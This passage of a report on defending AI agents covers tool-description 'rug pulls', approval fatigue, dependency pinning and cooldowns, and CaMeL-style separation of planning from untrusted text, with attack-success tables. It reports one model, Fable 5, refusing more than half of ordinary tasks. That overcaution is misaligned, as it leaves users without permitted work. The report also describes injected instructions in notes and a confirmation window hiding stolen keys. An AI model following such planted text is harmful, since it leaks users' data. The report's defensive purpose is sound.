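Operators can also pin live data by keeping a copy. LiteLLM's *Custom Model Cost Map* explains how to use the bundled copy of the price list instead of downloading it, or load a copy from the operator's own servers. Whoever hosts the copy then has to keep it up to date. When only a few prices are wrong, LiteLLM recommends correcting those entries instead. But if an operator sets a model's basic price and leaves out the higher rate for long requests, LiteLLM charges long requests at the basic price without warning.

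### Asking again after a change

When a client detects that an approved tool description has changed, it can reject the new text, accept it or ask someone. Asking prevents the basic rug pull. It doesn't catch text that was harmful from the start, or a server that changes what a tool does without changing its description.

The main drawback of reviewing changes is that it takes people's attention. If someone reviewed 20 changed descriptions a month and one change in 1,000 were hostile, they would see a hostile one about every 50 months, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

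Older research suggests that most users pay little attention to permission requests. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

People don't ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied about 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Firefox users clicked through only a third of certificate warnings. The warnings' design probably explains some of the difference between browsers, although their users may also have differed.

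There is less evidence on agents. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, but attention tends to slip when refusals are rare. Careful reading isn't always enough either. In Invariant's test of Cursor, the confirmation window hid the stolen keys.

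A client can reduce the number of approval prompts by basing them on what a tool can do, which is easier to judge than the wording of its description. It might accept a new description for a tool that only looks up the weather, but hold back one for a tool that sends email until an administrator has compared the versions. Even the weather tool's description can influence how the agent uses its other tools, so this works best when those tools have their own limits.

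### Fallbacks, validation and staged release

A bundled fallback protects against missing or unreadable content, but not against content that is valid but wrong. It can also discard an operator's corrections, since a brief network error at startup is enough to switch LiteLLM to its bundled price list. LiteLLM therefore tells operators to set an alert for when the bundled copy is in use.

LiteLLM falls back to its bundled price list if the downloaded one has fewer than 50 models or less than half as many as the bundled list. This validation catches an empty or truncated file, but it would accept a list with every price ten times too high. It also rejects legitimate short lists, so an operator who wants to supply prices for only three models has to copy the whole list and edit it, or lower the limits and accept more risk.

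Validating prose is harder, but a program can sometimes avoid it. If the program needs only a delivery date from a web page, it can have a model extract the date and reject any output that isn't one. The result can't contain an instruction, though the date may be false. This works only when the kind of answer needed is known in advance, and it discards everything else on the page, which could include a notice that the shop has closed.

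In a staged release, the publisher sends new content to a small group first and watches for problems. CrowdStrike promised to do this after its 2024 outage. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the eight million or more devices that crashed, and that stage had lasted longer than the 78 minutes the company took to withdraw the update, about 80,000 devices would have crashed.

Steering is often harder to see than a crash. If a change harms one task in 1,000 and the first stage covers 100 tasks, the chance of even one harmful result is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, and someone would still have to recognise it. Only the publisher can stage changes to a web page, so an agent's developer can't impose staging on a stranger's page. The developer can do something similar with copied content by giving a new version to a few agents first.

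Releasing content in stages delays it. LiteLLM's price list has a mild form of this delay, although it isn't released in stages. According to LiteLLM, maintainers often collect new entries on a separate branch and move them to the public list in batches, so a new model's price can appear a day or more after they approve it. That is tolerable for prices, but delay would be a bigger problem for Cloudflare's bot data, which is updated every five minutes. An hour-long first stage would leave most of Cloudflare's network using data that was at least an hour old.

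### Stability against freshness

After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had been verified. The following month, a flaw was reported in how LiteLLM checked access keys (CVE-2026-42208), which LiteLLM said affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone still pinned to 1.82.6 had avoided the password theft but was running software with a publicly known vulnerability. The advice was sound in March, but pinned versions need a scheduled date for review.

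Many developers use a dependency cooldown, which means waiting a few days before installing any new version in the hope that somebody else will spot an attack first. PyPI and its partners removed the malicious packages within three hours in March, and LiteLLM's October packages were removed even sooner. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both. Willison (2026) calls cooldowns "our best defense right now".

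A cooldown relies on other people finding the problem during the wait, which is also a weakness. In March, 13 users reported the packages to PyPI, and there would be fewer such reports if everybody waited three days. Cooldowns can still work because security companies scan new packages without installing them in real products. A three-day cooldown would do much less against a change that stayed harmless for a week.

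Urgent fixes need an exception to the cooldown, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip it for security updates by default. Waiting is also becoming riskier. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents let attackers turn a published fix into an attack before users have upgraded. It plans to give organisations the most serious fixes through a private registry before publishing them. This gives those with access time to upgrade but leaves everyone else unknowingly exposed for longer.

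PyPI also now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, so nobody can quietly add a harmful file to a version that people have trusted for years. This somewhat inconveniences honest maintainers, who must publish a new version to add a file to an older release.

No single setting suits everything an agent reads, because the cost of an old copy varies so much:

| Content | Harm from an old copy | Reasonable default |
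|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Almost none | Saved copy, or show nothing |
| Model prices | Wrong costs, especially for new models | Live copy with checks and a fallback |
| Tool descriptions | Failed calls after the tool changes | Approved copy, with review of changes |
| Software packages | Missing security fixes | Pinned version and a short wait, except for urgent fixes |
| List of dangerous websites | New dangerous sites get through | Live copy, with an alert if updates stop |
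| Pages found during research | Outdated answers | Live page, with limits on what the agent can do next |

The last row, research on the open web, is the hardest to protect. Someone who asks an agent for today's train disruptions needs today's page. A list of permitted sites can block many unknown sources, but a permitted site can still change, and the list makes the agent less useful for finding sources its user doesn't already know. The protection therefore has to come from how the agent handles text after reading it.

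### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to that colleague.
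2. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of which values came from untrusted sources, and checks each tool call against any security policies.

An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary, but it could not add another recipient, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The protection does not depend on a model recognising the instruction.

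*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the original CaMeL paper, reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance.

Later tests found greater drawbacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates parts of a job to others. They found that protecting each agent separately was not enough, because one agent could pass on untrusted text in a message that the next agent read as its instructions. Their design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions.

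They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each model and setup:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
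| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the measured benefit was in two older models. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and few succeeded against Fable 5, perhaps partly because Fable 5 refused more than half of the ordinary tasks even when there was no attack. The test used fixed attacks, though, and people who adapt their attacks have beaten every model in large contests. The stronger argument for CaMeL is its design, which should also protect against attacks that weren't in the test. That protection depends on the interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current one can miss some links between untrusted data and later values.

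On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test about managing industrial equipment, using CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. The word "comparable" understates losses of this size, although they do seem to shrink as models improve at planning.

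Most of the failed tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that result. Sometimes a tool returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the program continued regardless. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output in advance so that the planner can write code to handle it.

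Defences can also slow an agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences that filter text or add instructions to the prompt, because CaMeL writes whole programs where an ordinary agent would choose its next tool.

Planning in advance is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner writes out alternatives for what the agent might find, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. Leading models kept up to 57% of their performance under this system. Some small open-source models improved by up to 19%, so detailed planning can help weak models even though it limits strong ones.

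In Fides, another 2025 design, the planner chooses one action at a time without seeing the contents of tool results. Foerster and colleagues note that both designs work poorly when the untrusted content specifies the steps. For example, an agent that has to follow an installation guide it has just found can't do the job unless somebody decides to trust the guide.

Separation also doesn't ensure that the data is correct. The invoice-paying agent's planner might write a program that reads a supplier's account number from the supplier's website and pays that account. If an intruder changes the number, the program runs as planned and pays the wrong account. A security policy could require account numbers to come from the company's own records, but someone has to write that policy and keep the records current. Neither Peters-Gill and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues used such policies in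 their tests, so their studies don't show how much protection good policies would add or how much work they would block.

### Limits on what the agent may do

Limits enforced outside the model work regardless of what the agent has read. An agent that can reach only three websites can't send a file to a fourth. These limits also help against honest mistakes and harmful text that every earlier check missed.

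LiteLLM's October compromise shows what can happen without these measures. The company had an experimental platform on which agents proposed changes to its code, and it gave the platform an access token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. An intruder who got into the platform therefore gained owner-level power over every repository, without needing any agent to misbehave. A token that could only propose changes would have been enough for the agents' work and would have given the intruder much less power.

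Limiting what an agent can do doesn't prevent misuse of the actions it is still allowed to take. The invoice agent needs to make payments, so a ban on payments would make it useless. The company could set a maximum amount, permit only known accounts and require a phone call before adding a new one. Each rule delays some legitimate payments. For example, a supplier that really has changed banks will have to wait for the phone call.

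An organisation can also split a job so that no agent has every dangerous ability. One agent reads the open web but has no access to private files, while another handles the files but can't contact outsiders. The split does little good if the second agent treats the first one's notes as instructions, which is why the gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found is relevant here.

Restricting an agent can sometimes reduce interruptions for its users. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, with restricted access to files and the network, reduced permission prompts by 84%, because many actions inside the sandbox are safe enough to need no approval. This is probably better than asking about everything, since people can save their attention for requests to go beyond the limits. But the figure comes from the company's report on its own staff, and the reduction will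 be smaller for work that constantly needs outside services.

### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It recommends giving these applications only the access they need, keeping outside content separate and clearly marked, and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. Its list for agents, published in December 2025, treats tools and prompts loaded at runtime as part of the software supply chain and recommends pinning them. The lists are binding only where a contract or an organisation's policy adopts them.

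Britain's NCSC also issues non-binding advice. David C's article advises designers to plan for successful injections and suggests that language models may be the wrong choice where nobody can accept the remaining risk. The British government's 2025 code of practice on AI security, which the NCSC helped to develop, is voluntary.

In the United States, NIST's framework for managing AI risks is also voluntary, as is its 2024 supplement on generative AI, which covers indirect prompt injection. But federal agencies must apply controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to their information systems, except national security systems, which have their own rules. The catalogue includes controls on configuration changes, the integrity of software and information, and least privilege. NIST wrote them with conventional systems in mind, so an agency may have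 to decide whether a tool description on a supplier's server counts as part of its system's configuration. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions adapted to AI systems, including agents.
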